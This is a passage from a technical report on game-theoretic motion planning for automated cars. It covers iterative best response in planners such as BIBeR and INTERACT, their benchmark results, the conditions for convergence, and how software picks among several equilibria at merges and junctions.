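The distance term is negative. It sets a penalty of 1.5 for every path of another vehicle that would collide with this one or come too close, and scales each penalty by the current weight of that other path. The weight of the path itself then changes by

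$$w^{k+1}_{i,l} = w^k_{i,l}\; e^{\,c_i R^k_{i,l}}$$

where $c_i$ is the planner's confidence in its model of that driver, between 0 and 1. Multiplying the weight by the original probability gives the new one.

Suppose the automated car has only one path, which merges ahead of a human driver. LAformer predicts a 70 per cent chance that the human holds speed, which would cause a collision, and a 30 per cent chance that the human eases off. At full confidence, the first round multiplies the weight of holding speed by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, and leaves the weight of easing off unchanged. After rescaling, the chance that the human holds speed falls to 34 per cent, and after a second round to 10 per cent. With a confidence of 0.3, the first round would lower that chance only to 60 per cent.

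This rule moves gradually towards the better path, whereas an exact best response would switch to it at once. Its model of human drivers is also odd, because BIBeR computes progress and comfort only for the automated car. The rounds therefore change other drivers' predicted behaviour only in response to the risk of a collision, and their other preferences enter only through LAformer's probabilities. As a result, the loop models a driver who would rather risk a close call than lose a place as someone who gives way as soon as a car claims the gap.

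The confidence value limits the damage, because it falls when LAformer's forecast fits a driver's actual motion better than the rounds do. If $p_B$ is the likelihood of the observed motion under the path that the rounds favoured, and $p_F$ its likelihood under LAformer's, Bayes' rule gives

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{p_B\,c}{p_B\,c + p_F\,(1-c)}$$

If the confidence starts at 0.5, an observation that fits the rounds' prediction four times as well as LAformer's raises it to 0.8, and a second such observation raises it to 0.94. An observation that fits LAformer's prediction four times as well lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2.

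Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, whose score out of 100 combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. They also used interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes built by hand, 30 of which are lane changes in light to heavy traffic. The fairest comparison is with SPDM on its own, which generates its candidates in the same way but assumes that every other vehicle will hold its speed. A third version, BIBeR-CV, first filters the candidates with that constant-speed forecast, then runs the rounds on the rest.

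The results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. In the table, "learned" traffic is controlled by SMART, a neural network trained on human driving, and "rule-based" traffic follows a formula for keeping its distance from the car in front.

| Scenes | Traffic | SPDM | BIBeR | BIBeR-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes (interPlan) | Learned | 63.40 | 70.03 | 66.04 |
| Hard scenes (nuPlan) | Learned | 75.01 | 75.72 | 76.25 |
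| Routine scenes (nuPlan validation set) | Learned | 88.53 | 87.36 | 89.57 |
| Routine scenes (nuPlan random test set) | Learned | 89.50 | 86.50 | 90.22 |
| Lane changes (interPlan) | Rule-based | 84.07 | 81.17 | 84.53 |
| Hard scenes (nuPlan) | Rule-based | 80.75 | 79.57 | 83.00 |
| Routine scenes (nuPlan validation set) | Rule-based | 92.72 | 89.79 | 92.75 |
| Routine scenes (nuPlan random test set) | Rule-based | 92.54 | 90.92 | 93.01 |

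BIBeR's best result is in the first row, where modelling the interaction adds more than six points. But there are only 30 scenes, so one scene going from complete failure to a perfect score moves the average by 3.3 points. Most of the gain came from safer spacing. BIBeR stayed more than 0.95 seconds from a collision throughout 26 of the 30 scenes, against 20 for SPDM. It made slightly less progress than SPDM (50.29 against 51.95), so the interaction model did not make the car merge more boldly on average. Its ride was also less comfortable.

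On routine scenes, BIBeR did worse than SPDM. Most of these scenes involve little negotiation, so a constant-speed forecast is nearly right, and modeling how drivers react mainly adds chances for error. With rule-based traffic, BIBeR did worse everywhere, even on lane changes. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to LAformer, which learned from human drivers and forecasts rule-based cars badly. The filter solved that problem, but in learned traffic it removed more than half of the gain on lane changes, probably because a constant-speed forecast rules out merges that need another driver to make room.

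When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced LAformer with a more sophisticated model that predicts all the vehicles jointly, taken from the earlier planner GameFormer, their planner's score on the hard scenes fell from 79.57 to 70.92. They explain that a joint forecast already determines who yields to whom, so the planner has no alternatives left to choose between in its best-response rounds.

### How many rounds are worth running

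After its first round, BIBeR gained only about one more point on the random scenes with rule-based traffic. In this routine traffic, the later rounds mostly reversed a small loss of safety from the first. Before the first round, when its candidates were still unranked, the car scored 46.97 on progress and 99.29 on avoiding collisions that it would have caused. After one round, progress rose to 86.69 and the collision score fell to 98.04. By the third round, the collision score was back up to 98.93 and progress had hardly changed.

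Harder scenes did not need many more rounds. Distelzweig and colleagues tried zero, one, two and ten rounds on several benchmarks and found that two did about as well as ten. On the hard scenes, the planner settled after an average of 1.33 rounds when the car was standing in traffic and 2.22 on left turns. They also found that the probabilities became steadily more concentrated, so the planner did not swing between outcomes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each round's update compounds the previous one, and the probabilities would narrow towards the best path even if the rewards stayed the same.

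The order of updates mattered much more than the number of rounds. BIBeR always updates the automated car first, so the other drivers adapt to its choice. When Distelzweig and colleagues updated the car last, BIBeR behaved more like a predict-then-plan system, and its scores dropped significantly.

The time an extra round takes depends on the design. BIBeR takes 172 milliseconds with one round, mostly for work it does before that round starts, and each further round adds about 8.5 milliseconds. Cutting ten rounds to two would save about 70 milliseconds but still miss a target of 100, though Distelzweig and colleagues expect that a faster programming language would close the gap. Each round of IBR-GCS took about two and a half minutes, so an unnecessary one would be a serious delay. Li and colleagues chose two rounds for SGTP, the same number that IBR-GCS needed and that BIBeR could have stopped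 at. None of these tests was designed to find scenes where a third round changes who goes first, so they provide little evidence about long stand-offs between evenly matched drivers.

### One reaction for each intention

A newer planner with the same lead researcher drops the rounds. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that other drivers respond more to what a car is trying to do than to its exact path. For example, a driver who lets a car in would do so whether it crossed the line half a metre earlier or later. The planner can therefore use one forecast of the reaction for many similar paths.

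INTERACT first picks five rough paths for the automated car that differ as much as possible, such as an early merge at speed and a late, slow one. For each path, it runs SMART, the network that also controls the learned traffic, and forces the automated car to follow that path. SMART generates all the vehicles' motion in half-second pieces, so the other vehicles respond during the manoeuvre. INTERACT then improves each path by sampling, penalising large departures from it, and carries out the best of the five.

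The penalty matters because the forecast reaction is only valid near the path that produced it. Without the penalty, the car's progress score on the hard scenes rose by 4 points, but its time-to-collision score fell by 6.3. The car had begun to rely on a driver making room for a manoeuvre different from the one the driver reacted to in the forecast.

In tests with rule-based traffic, INTERACT scored higher than BIBeR-CV on the interPlan lane changes (89.07 against 84.53) and on nuPlan's hard scenes (85.28 against 83.00). BIBeR-CV scored higher on nuPlan's random scenes (93.01 against 92.48) and on interPlan as a whole (60.05 against 58.29). TerraZero, a driving policy trained through self-play in traffic made up of copies of itself, scored higher than both on interPlan, with 70.87.

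INTERACT's most useful test of interaction changed only the forecast. When the forecast ignored the automated car's intentions, the lane-change score fell by 4.36 points because the car made less progress. The same change raised the score on the hard scenes by 0.14. Like the first row of the BIBeR table, this suggests that modelling reactions helps in contested lane changes and hardly anywhere else, though the same caution about 30 scenes applies.

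INTERACT is no faster than BIBeR. Generating a path takes 32.6 milliseconds and refining it takes 31.8. Forecasting takes 17.2 milliseconds for each half-second piece, and the planner needs ten pieces, so the total is about 236 milliseconds even if the planner handles all five paths in parallel.

### Tests with real vehicles

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, and road tests of game-based planners have been small. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, an automated Renault Zoé met a human-driven car at a junction without lights on a closed test track at Versailles-Satory in France. The cars approached from opposite directions and both turned left, so they had to settle who would go first. The field test in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) involved five to twelve vehicles at junctions and roundabouts,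 but only two or three were physical cars. The human-driven vehicles were virtual, so the test could show that the planner runs on real cars but not how it performs with a human driver in a real car.

Panahandeh and colleagues tested their planner on WATonoBus, an automated shuttle with a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour that drives around the University of Waterloo in Canada. On a rainy day, a parked car pulled out into the road as the shuttle approached its stop. The planner steered the shuttle left, past the car, and then back to its usual path. This was a real merge with a human driver, but it was a single encounter. The planner's model also held the other driver's speed constant, so the planner could not negotiate over who slowed down.

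The test also showed that the shuttle's sensors could misplace the centre of the other car, a problem that simulations usually leave out. They placed it near the car's rear at one moment and near its front left corner at another. For an ordinary car, that is an error of up to about two metres, and the gap ahead of a merging car used in the calculation may be only ten metres.

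## When the iteration converges

Plans that stop changing form a Nash equilibrium, but they may never stop changing. In the two-car gap example, where each driver makes up half of whatever the other leaves undone, the plans settled within a few rounds. In the payoff table for merging, the plans cycled when both drivers updated simultaneously. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, note that iterative best response has no general guarantee of convergence when the vehicles' motion is nonlinear and the collision constraints are non-convex. Both conditions hold in realistic driving. Existing guarantees depend on particular features of the drivers' cost functions.

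### Reactions weaker than what provoked them

If the car in the gap example gains one second more, the human's best response is to ease off by half a second less. The car's best response to that is to gain another quarter of a second. A one-second change therefore shrinks to a quarter of a second, then to a sixteenth, and soon disappears.

To state this generally, write $R_A(x_H)$ for the car's best response to the human's plan and $R_H(x_A)$ for the human's best response to the car's. One sequential round takes the car's plan from $x_A$ to $R_A(R_H(x_A))$, so a small change in $x_A$ reaches the other end of the round multiplied by both slopes. The iteration converges if there is a number $c$ such that

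$$|R_A'(x_H)|\;|R_H'(x_A)| \le c < 1 \quad \text{for all plans.}$$

Mathematicians call such a round a contraction, because any two starting plans finish it at most $c$ times as far apart as they began. The equilibrium doesn't move, so each round reduces a plan's distance from it to at most $c$ times what it was. In the gap example $c$ is 1/4, and five rounds cut the error to less than a thousandth of its first value. Convergence depends only on the product of the two drivers' reaction rates, so a nervous driver who reacts by 1.5 seconds to every second can still settle with one who reacts by half a second, since the product is 0.75, which is less than 1.

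A contraction brings any two points closer together at each step, so it can have only one equilibrium, because two equilibria would stay the same distance apart. The iteration therefore can't be a contraction in a contested merge, where "car first" and "human first" are both equilibria. The gap example meets the contraction condition because it assumes the drivers have already settled who goes first.

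With more drivers, each one reacts to several others at once. The iteration still converges if, for every driver, the absolute slopes with respect to all the other drivers add up to less than 1. If every other driver's plan is within $e$ of the equilibrium, that driver's reply then lands closer than $e$, whether the drivers update in turn or all at once. In the gap example each slope is 1/2, so the sum is 1/2 for two cars, 1 for three and 1.5 for four, and the guarantee fails from three cars on. Drivers who dislike changing speed more react less. If each minded it three times as much, the slope would be 1/4, and the condition would hold for up to four cars.

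*Mean Field Game-Based Interactive Trajectory Planning Using Physics-Inspired Unified Potential Fields* (2025) extends the contraction argument to heavy traffic. Each vehicle responds to the overall distribution of traffic instead of to every other vehicle separately, and the paper proves that there is a single equilibrium, which the best-response iteration approaches exponentially fast. The proof assumes convex costs, so a plan halfway between two good plans is never worse than both of them. Collision penalties are not convex, because a plan halfway between passing ahead of a car and passing behind it hits the car.

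### One function that every driver lowers

The gap example also converges for another reason, which doesn't depend on the size of the reactions. A game is a potential game if one shared function $\Phi$ records every driver's gain or loss from changing plan:

$$J_i(s_i', s_j) - J_i(s_i, s_j) = \Phi(s_i', s_j) - \Phi(s_i, s_j)$$

for each driver $i$, any two plans $s_i$ and $s_i'$, and any plan $s_j$ of the other driver. For the two cars, this function is

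$$\Phi = x_A^2 + x_H^2 + (2 - x_A - x_H)^2.$$

When the car changes $x_A$, the term $x_H^2$ in $\Phi$ stays the same, and the rest of $\Phi$ is the car's own cost. The same holds for the human with the roles swapped. So when either one lowers its own cost, $\Phi$ falls by the same amount. Over the steps in the earlier table, $\Phi$ goes 4, 2, 1.5, 1.375, 1.344 and approaches 1.333. Because $\Phi$ is a sum of squares, it can't fall below zero, so the reductions must shrink to zero.

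The potential $\Phi$ differs from the drivers' total cost because it counts the missing part of the gap once, whereas both drivers' costs include it. In the third step, the car cuts its contribution from 1 second to 0.75. Its own cost falls from 1.25 to 1.125, but the human's rises from 0.5 to 0.81, so the total goes up while $\Phi$ goes down.

*Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to give two guarantees for planners. If each driver has a finite list of possible plans, the loop must stop after finitely many steps, because every switch to a better plan lowers $\Phi$ and so no combination of plans can repeat. If plans vary continuously, the savings can keep shrinking forever, as in the gap example, so Liu and colleagues let a driver change plan only if the change saves at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$.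 Each update then lowers $\Phi$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and since $\Phi$ has a lower bound, the number of updates is finite. The loop ends at an approximate equilibrium, in which no driver could save more than $\varepsilon$.

For the two cars, $\Phi$ starts at 4 and can't go below 1.333, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the theorem allows at most 266 updates. The loop stops after four because a fifth would save only 0.008, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

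### Which driving costs qualify

Liu and colleagues show that a game has a potential if each driver's cost is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the driver's own plan, and can cover speed, comfort, fuel and keeping to the centre of the lane. The second adds up penalties for pairs of vehicles, and each penalty must be the same for both drivers in the pair. The potential is then the sum of the first part over all drivers, plus each pair's penalty counted once. The simple merging cost at the start of this report has this form as long as both drivers use the same safety term.

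In Liu and colleagues' lane-changing simulation, five vehicles share a three-lane motorway. When two vehicles are within 7 metres of each other lengthwise and 4.5 metres sideways, both incur the same penalty. Liu and colleagues write that most published cost functions for automated cars fit the template or need only slight changes. Racing cost functions are an exception. The one Williams and colleagues wrote for their trucks penalised only the truck behind for a collision.

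The requirement of equal penalties looks unrealistic, since some drivers worry about close calls far more than others. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, relax it by giving each driver $i$ a weight $w_i$ on the shared safety penalty. Dividing that driver's whole cost by $w_i$ changes none of the driver's choices, and it makes the penalties equal again. If the human in the gap example cared four times as much about the gap, with a cost of $x_H^2 + 4(2 - x_A - x_H)^2$, the function

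$$\Phi^w = x_A^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_H^2 + (2 - x_A - x_H)^2$$

would fall by a quarter of whatever the human saved. It would still fall with every improvement, which is all the argument needs. The two drivers must still agree on what counts as close, even if they mind it to different degrees.

Chen and colleagues prove that a sequential round never raises this weighted potential, and that any set of plans the iteration keeps returning to is an equilibrium. The second result assumes that each driver always has exactly one best response. A driver has two when going ahead and dropping behind are equally good, and drivers are close to this situation in the merges where negotiation matters most.

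Costs can also be entirely separate, with only a hard safety rule connecting the drivers. Käfer and colleagues designed IBR-GCS, their gap-searching planner, this way, and the potential is then the sum of all the drivers' costs. A driver who finds a lower-cost plan within the rule lowers the sum without changing anyone else's cost. The rule has to be the same for both drivers, though, because if one insists on 30 metres and the other accepts 10, the second can make a move that breaks the first one's rule.

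Liu and colleagues prove that the joint plan with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, so once a designer has written down the potential, a planner can search for that plan directly instead of iterating best responses. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a controller that does this for an automated vehicle and one other vehicle. It tries every combination of the two vehicles' accelerations, predicts the resulting motion, and keeps the combination with the lowest potential.

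Comparing every combination of manoeuvres works well for two vehicles, but the number of combinations grows quickly as vehicles are added. In the lane-changing simulation, each driver has seven accelerations and three lane options, or 21 manoeuvres, and plans to hold the chosen one for four seconds. Five drivers have about 4.1 million combinations, but a round of best responses compares only 21 manoeuvres for each driver, or 105 in all.

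### Plans that move in the same direction

The iteration can also converge because of the direction in which drivers react. In a supermodular game, each driver's best response to a higher plan from another driver is to raise their own. If everyone starts at their lowest plan, the first round can only raise the plans, which raises the best responses to them, and so on until the plans settle.

In an example by Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, two cars start level with each other. The first has a goal one unit ahead, the second has a goal one unit behind, and both would like to finish half a unit apart. If either car moves further forward, the other's best reply is to shift forward by half as much. When both start from a plan of −1, the first car's plans are 0, 0.25 and 0.3125, approaching 1/3, and the second's are −0.5, −0.375 and −0.344, approaching −1/3.

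The gap example looks like the opposite case, because a driver who does more lets the other do less. With two drivers, this depends only on how the plans are labelled. If the human's plan is measured as the number of seconds left undone, it rises as the car gains more seconds. Relabelling doesn't work with three drivers, because reversing the measure for one still leaves the other two plans moving in opposite directions.

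### Three cars and one gap

Suppose a merging car is two seconds short of the room it needs, and three drivers can help. The driver ahead of the gap can speed up, the driver behind can slow down, and the merging car can match the lane's speed sooner, which reduces the room it needs. Each has the same cost function as before, so each one's best response is to make up half of the shortfall the other two leave.

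| Round | Everyone updates at once | Drivers update in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.625, 0.563, 0.406 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.516, 0.539, 0.473 |
| Limit | none | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

When all three drivers update at once, each sees that nobody is helping and plans to provide one second. In the next round, each sees the other two together providing the full two seconds and plans to do nothing, and the cycle repeats forever. The game does have a potential, $\Phi$, but the argument that updates lower it applies only when one driver changes plan at a time. Here $\Phi$ is 4 both when all three do nothing and when all three provide a full second, so updating together never lowers it. If the drivers update in turn, they bring $\Phi$ down to 1, with each contributing half a second.

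This pattern also appears when firms choose how much to produce. In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) study a market in which each firm's best output is half the demand the others leave unmet, after allowing for its costs. The gap example uses the same rule. When all the firms adjust at once, two reach equilibrium, three can oscillate steadily, and more than three become unstable. Output can't be negative, which limits the swings, and Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the firms end up either at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two steps. If the firms adjust one at a time, they reach the equilibrium.

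A planner that updates every car at once and stops after a fixed number of rounds would not detect the cycle. It would predict that everyone makes room after an odd number of rounds and that nobody does after an even number. Updating the cars one at a time avoids the cycle, as does moving each car only part of the way to its best response in each round. If the three drivers went halfway, they would move from 0 to 0.5 in the first round and stay there.

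### Left or right

In some games, iterative best response never converges because one player can always do better by switching. For example, a car may try to overtake a slower one on a track while the slower car tries to block it. Each chooses left or right, and the car behind gets past only if they choose different sides.

If the car behind goes left, the blocker's best response is left. The car behind then prefers right, the blocker follows right, and the car behind prefers left again. Updating both at once gives the same four combinations in the same cycle. In every combination one driver would rather switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each driver makes a definite choice. The game can't have a potential either, because each switch benefits the driver who makes it, and a potential would have to fall four times in a row and end where it started.

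In theory, the remedy is a mixed strategy, in which a driver chooses at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. On the track, both drivers should pick each side half the time. Neither can then gain by changing, because the other is equally likely to pick either side.

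The probabilities change if one side is easier to pass on. Suppose an unblocked attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the left, where there is more room, and 40 per cent on the right. At equilibrium the blocker covers the left two times in three, and the car behind goes left one time in three. The car behind gets past in about 27 per cent of attempts whichever side it picks.

The plain loop can't find these probabilities. Against an opponent who mixes correctly, either side is an equally good choice, so a best response never picks out the right mixture. An older procedure called fictitious play can find them. In its classical form, which Chen and colleagues describe, each player records how often the other has made each choice and responds to those frequencies instead of to the latest choice. In a two-player contest like this one, where one driver's gain is the other's loss, the recorded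 frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium.

Random choices suit racing better than motorway driving, where other drivers rely on predicting what a car will do. The merging table from earlier has a mixed equilibrium as well as two pure ones. In the mixed equilibrium, the car merges ahead 20 per cent of the time, the human eases off 79 per cent of the time, and both go for the same space about once in 23 encounters. Liu and colleagues consider only pure equilibria in their lane-changing planner, on the grounds that a strategy usually stands for a manoeuvre.

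### Ahead or behind

A loop can also settle on plans that are not true best responses, because many solvers stay on the side of the human's car where they started. Suppose the automated car would ideally be 2 metres ahead of the human's car but has to stay at least 10 metres away. Its best option is 10 metres ahead, which is 8 metres from its ideal place. But if one of these solvers starts with a plan behind the human, it will settle on 10 metres behind, which is 12 metres from the ideal place.

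If the human's plan also settles, the result is what Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari define as a local generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by switching to a nearby permitted plan.

Solving each problem exactly can make convergence harder. If the human will be slightly behind the car's ideal position, the car's best response is to go ahead. If the human's plan moves forward by 20 centimetres, putting the human slightly in front of that position, the best response is to drop behind, and the car's plan jumps by almost 20 metres. This change is almost a hundred times larger than the one that caused it, so the best response is far from a contraction. A solver that keeps the car on the same side of the human, either ahead or behind, never makes that jump, so its iteration converges more easily.

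### When each best response is slightly wrong

Even a solver that considers both sides may return a plan that is only close to the best. Käfer and colleagues allow for this in IBR-GCS, because its relaxation can produce fractions of manoeuvres. They define a driver's regret as how much that driver could still lower their cost by switching to the best permitted plan. They prove that if the cost of every computed response is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ above that of the true best response, then in the long run no driver's regret exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$.

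To prove this, suppose a driver has a regret of $\bar\varepsilon + \eta$ on their turn, for some $\eta > 0$. The computed response leaves at most $\bar\varepsilon$ of regret, so the update lowers the potential by at least $\eta$. The potential is bounded below, so drops of at least $\eta$ can happen only finitely many times.

The argument does not cover the case where a driver is already at the best plan and the computed response is worse by up to $\bar\varepsilon$. That update raises the potential. With six cars and an error of up to 0.01, five rises of 0.01 could offset a fall of 0.05, and the same large regret could return in every round. The planner could prevent this by keeping the old plan whenever the new one is worse. The potential would then never rise, and the limit would hold for each driver at their turn.

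In 100 simulations of four cars with random positions, speeds and preferences, the potential fell in every round, so the complication did not show up. The assumption that the error is bounded is harder to check. Käfer and colleagues point out that the relaxation can be arbitrarily inaccurate in special cases.

### Games that almost have a potential

Payoffs rarely fit the definition of a potential game exactly, and those in the merging table do not. Suppose the car is merging and the human is easing off, and the drivers then go through all four cells by changing one choice at a time. The driver who changes gains −12 when the human switches to holding speed, 11 when the car then waits, −3 when the human eases off again and 3 when the car goes back to merging. These gains add up to −1. In a potential game they would add up to zero, because the potential would return to its starting value. Spreading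 the discrepancy evenly over the four changes gives a function whose changes match each driver's gains to within 0.25.

*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2023) presents an algorithm that replaces any driving game with its closest potential game in this way. The planner solves the replacement, and its solution may not be an equilibrium of the original game. The paper also defines a robustness margin, the largest error in the costs for which the computed equilibrium is still an equilibrium under the true costs. In the merging table, a driver who alone deviates from either pure equilibrium loses at least 3, so each payoff could be wrong by up to 1.5 and both would remain equilibria. The margin covers mistakes about what the human wants too, up to the same size.

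Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024), in *α-RACER*, built a racing planner on a function whose change matches any driver's gain from changing plan to within $\alpha$. Racers want high scores, so the planner looks for the joint plan that maximises the function. If it finds one within $\lambda$ of the maximum, no driver can gain more than $\lambda + \alpha$ by deviating. A larger gain would raise the function by more than $\lambda$, which would put it above its maximum.

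They trained a neural network to act as this function, using 4,000 simulated races between three cars. On the training data, its median error was about 2 per cent of the range of the drivers' long-run scores, and its error stayed within 10 per cent of that range. During a race, the planner only has to maximise the network's output, with no best-response rounds.

The planner won 73 of 99 simulated races against two opponents that used iterative best response, which won 22 and 4. Kalaria and colleagues suggest that the loop may not converge and that it planned only two seconds ahead. The short horizon could account for much of the result. In the race they illustrate, the opponent overtook on a straight and lost the place again at the next bend. The test doesn't show how often the loop failed to converge, and the opponents' software was reconstructed from published methods.

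The small median error is surprising, given that the game of left or right has no potential. In that game, any function must be wrong about at least one of the drivers' gains by at least the full value of the pass, because its changes over the four moves must cancel out, while each move gains a driver that much. The median error is probably small because such moments are brief and worth little compared with a score that reflects long-run progress. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the function fits the drivers' gains at one contested corner.

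### Knowing only how the other driver responds

All these results assume the planner can solve the human's problem, which requires a cost function for the human. *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) replaces this function with a response map, which gives the human's reply to each plan the car might choose. A designer could estimate the map from simulations or recorded encounters. The planner looks up the reply to the car's current plan, holds it fixed, moves the plan a small step in the direction that lowers the car's own cost, and repeats.

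They prove that this converges at a steady rate, from any starting plan, if

$$\mu > L_{12}\,L_2.$$

$\mu$ measures how sharply the car's cost rises as its plan moves away from the best one, $L_{12}$ measures how strongly the human's plan shifts the slope of the car's cost, and $L_2$ is the most the human's reply can change per unit of change in the car's plan. The ratio $L_{12}/\mu$ limits how far the car's best response can move when the human's plan changes by one unit, so this is another form of the two-driver contraction condition. In the gap example, $\mu = 4$, $L_{12} = 2$ and $L_2 = 0.5$, so the condition holds easily.

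The plans still settle if the map has an error, but the point where they settle shifts by an amount at most proportional to the error. In the gap example, if the map's estimate of the time the human will provide is 0.3 seconds too high, the car plans to gain 0.47 seconds instead of 0.67, and the real gap is 1.23 seconds instead of 1.33.

The proof covers two players with no shared constraint, so it does not apply to a hard minimum distance between the cars. It also requires the driver's reply to change gradually with the car's plan. If the driver makes room up to a point and then refuses, the reply jumps, and no finite $L_2$ describes it. The numerical test was a simulated tug-of-war over a cart.

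### Settling once and settling over time

A moving car faces a new game every fraction of a second and rarely needs to solve one completely. Liu and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Newton Methods in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a planner can stop each calculation early, start the next one from the unfinished answer, and stay within a bounded distance of the true equilibrium. In the gap example, one sequential round cuts the error to a quarter. If the equilibrium shifts by 0.3 seconds between replans and the car runs one round each time, the error after each round levels off at no more than 0.1 seconds.

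The limit depends on how fast the game changes, and it changes fastest when the cars are close together. In *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, Liu and Liu (2026) simulated five vehicles crossing a junction and replanning every 0.24 seconds, with only two or three optimiser steps per problem. They compared the plans with those of a much slower solver. The errors were small for the first 2.4 seconds and after 9.6 seconds, but larger in between, when the vehicles were near the middle of the junction and accuracy mattered most. The errors stayed within limits throughout. The simulation did not include a driver who departed from the model.

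When there are two equilibria, a planner could converge every time and still switch from merging ahead to merging behind between replans. Initializing each replan with the previous solution makes this less likely.

The computed rounds also use a modelled human's reactions, which may differ from the real driver's. Suppose the car in the gap example treats the human's current behaviour as fixed at each replan and moves to its best response, offsetting half of any change in that behaviour. A driver who objects to being hurried might withdraw more than two seconds of help for every second the car gains. The product of the two reactions would then exceed 1, and each adjustment would be larger than the last until the car or the driver reached the limit of the brakes or the road. The computed rounds would still converge, because the modelled human withdraws only half a second for every second the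 car gains.

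## When there are several equilibria: who goes first

A contested merge or junction usually has more than one equilibrium, each favouring a different driver, and iterative best response finds only one of them when it converges. In the simplest case, an automated car and a human driver reach a crossing without lights or signs at the same moment from different roads. Each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets a payoff of 2 and the one who waits gets 1. If both yield, each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −10.

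| | Human yields | Human goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Car yields** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The car does better by going if the human yields (2 against 0) and by yielding if the human goes (1 against −10). The human faces the same choice, so both cells in which exactly one driver goes are pure Nash equilibria. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, notes that many driving interactions have this pair of equilibria, and that choosing between them takes extra assumptions about conventions or precedence.

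There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the human goes with probability $p$, the car's average payoff is $2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p$ for going and $p$ for yielding. These are equal when $p = 2/13$, or about 15 per cent. The payoffs are symmetric, so the car goes with the same probability. The two then crash in about 2.4 per cent of encounters and both wait in 72 per cent, and each gets an average payoff of 0.15. The mixed equilibrium gives both drivers the same payoff, but both would be better off in either pure one, where even the driver who waits gets 1.

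### How the software picks a winner

If the drivers update in turn, iterative best response ends at one of the pure equilibria. The first guess and the order of updates determine which one.

| First guess | Car updates first | Human updates first |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | Car goes first | Human goes first |
| Both go | Human goes first | Car goes first |
| Car goes, human yields | Car goes first | Car goes first |
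| Car yields, human goes | Human goes first | Human goes first |

The driver who updates first responds to the initial guess, and the other driver then adapts to that choice. If the initial guess is already an equilibrium, it stays the same whichever driver updates first.

The payoffs are the same in every row and don't break the tie. The drivers' payoffs add up to 3 in both equilibria. The game's potential also has the same value at both, so a planner that searches directly for the best potential can't break the tie either.

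If the loop starts from a probabilistic forecast, a tiny difference in that forecast can decide who goes first. Going is the car's best response only if the chance that the human goes is below 15.4 per cent, so the car goes first if the forecast is 15 per cent and the human goes first if it is 16 per cent. If the penalty for a crash were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent, and the car would yield unless it was almost certain that the human would.

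Dai and colleagues saw this dependence in their merging simulation. With the same initial conditions but random starting plans, the iteration usually led the car to merge in front of the other vehicle, but occasionally behind it. These were the only two equilibria they found.

The loop can also miss the best equilibrium when one is clearly better. In an example from *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026), two players each choose a number, and the potential is highest when both choose 0. If the first player starts at 4, the loop ends at 4 and −4. The paper also includes a proof that, in its class of games, the loop reaches the best equilibrium if the players' shared benefit is differentiable (has no kinks or jumps). Smoothing the collision penalty does not solve the problem for two cars at a crossing, because a gradual change from going first to going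 second still passes through a collision.

### Claiming the gap

Suppose the automated car and the human both aim to reach a merge point in 6 seconds. A hard constraint requires them to arrive at least 2 seconds apart, and neither can arrive in under 5 seconds without speeding. Each driver's cost is the square of the number of seconds by which they miss their target. In the first guess, both hang back, and the car arrives after 10 seconds and the human after 12.

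If the car updates first, nothing is in its way, so it plans to arrive at 6 seconds, at no cost. The human would have to arrive by 4 seconds to go ahead, which is impossible, so the human's best plan is to arrive at 8 seconds, at a cost of 4. In the next round, the car already has its ideal plan and the human cannot arrive earlier without breaking the rule, so the loop stops. If the human updates first, the human arrives at 6 seconds and the car at 8.

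The result is unequal as well as arbitrary. The car could arrive after 5 seconds and the human after 7, each one second off their preferred time. This is also a generalised Nash equilibrium, with a total cost of 2 instead of 4. The loop doesn't reach it because a car that already has the 6-second slot would only raise its own cost by arriving earlier. In the earlier gap example, a short gap raised both drivers' costs, so they shared the adjustment, whereas here the driver who updates second makes all of it.

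Updating first helps a driver only if the initial guess about the other driver leaves the slot open. If the car updates first but initially assumes that the human will hold speed and arrive after 6 seconds, the slot is taken and the car plans to arrive after 8. The human then has no reason to change. A designer can therefore favour either driver through the choice of initial guess, without an explicit priority rule.

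The gap-searching planner by Käfer and colleagues has this structure, since each car rules out every stretch of road that the others' current plans occupy. They suggest updating the cars in random order or in order of priority. A random order would stop the software from always favouring the same car. But in any one encounter, the human driver couldn't see which order the software had picked.

### When the drivers settle on different equilibria

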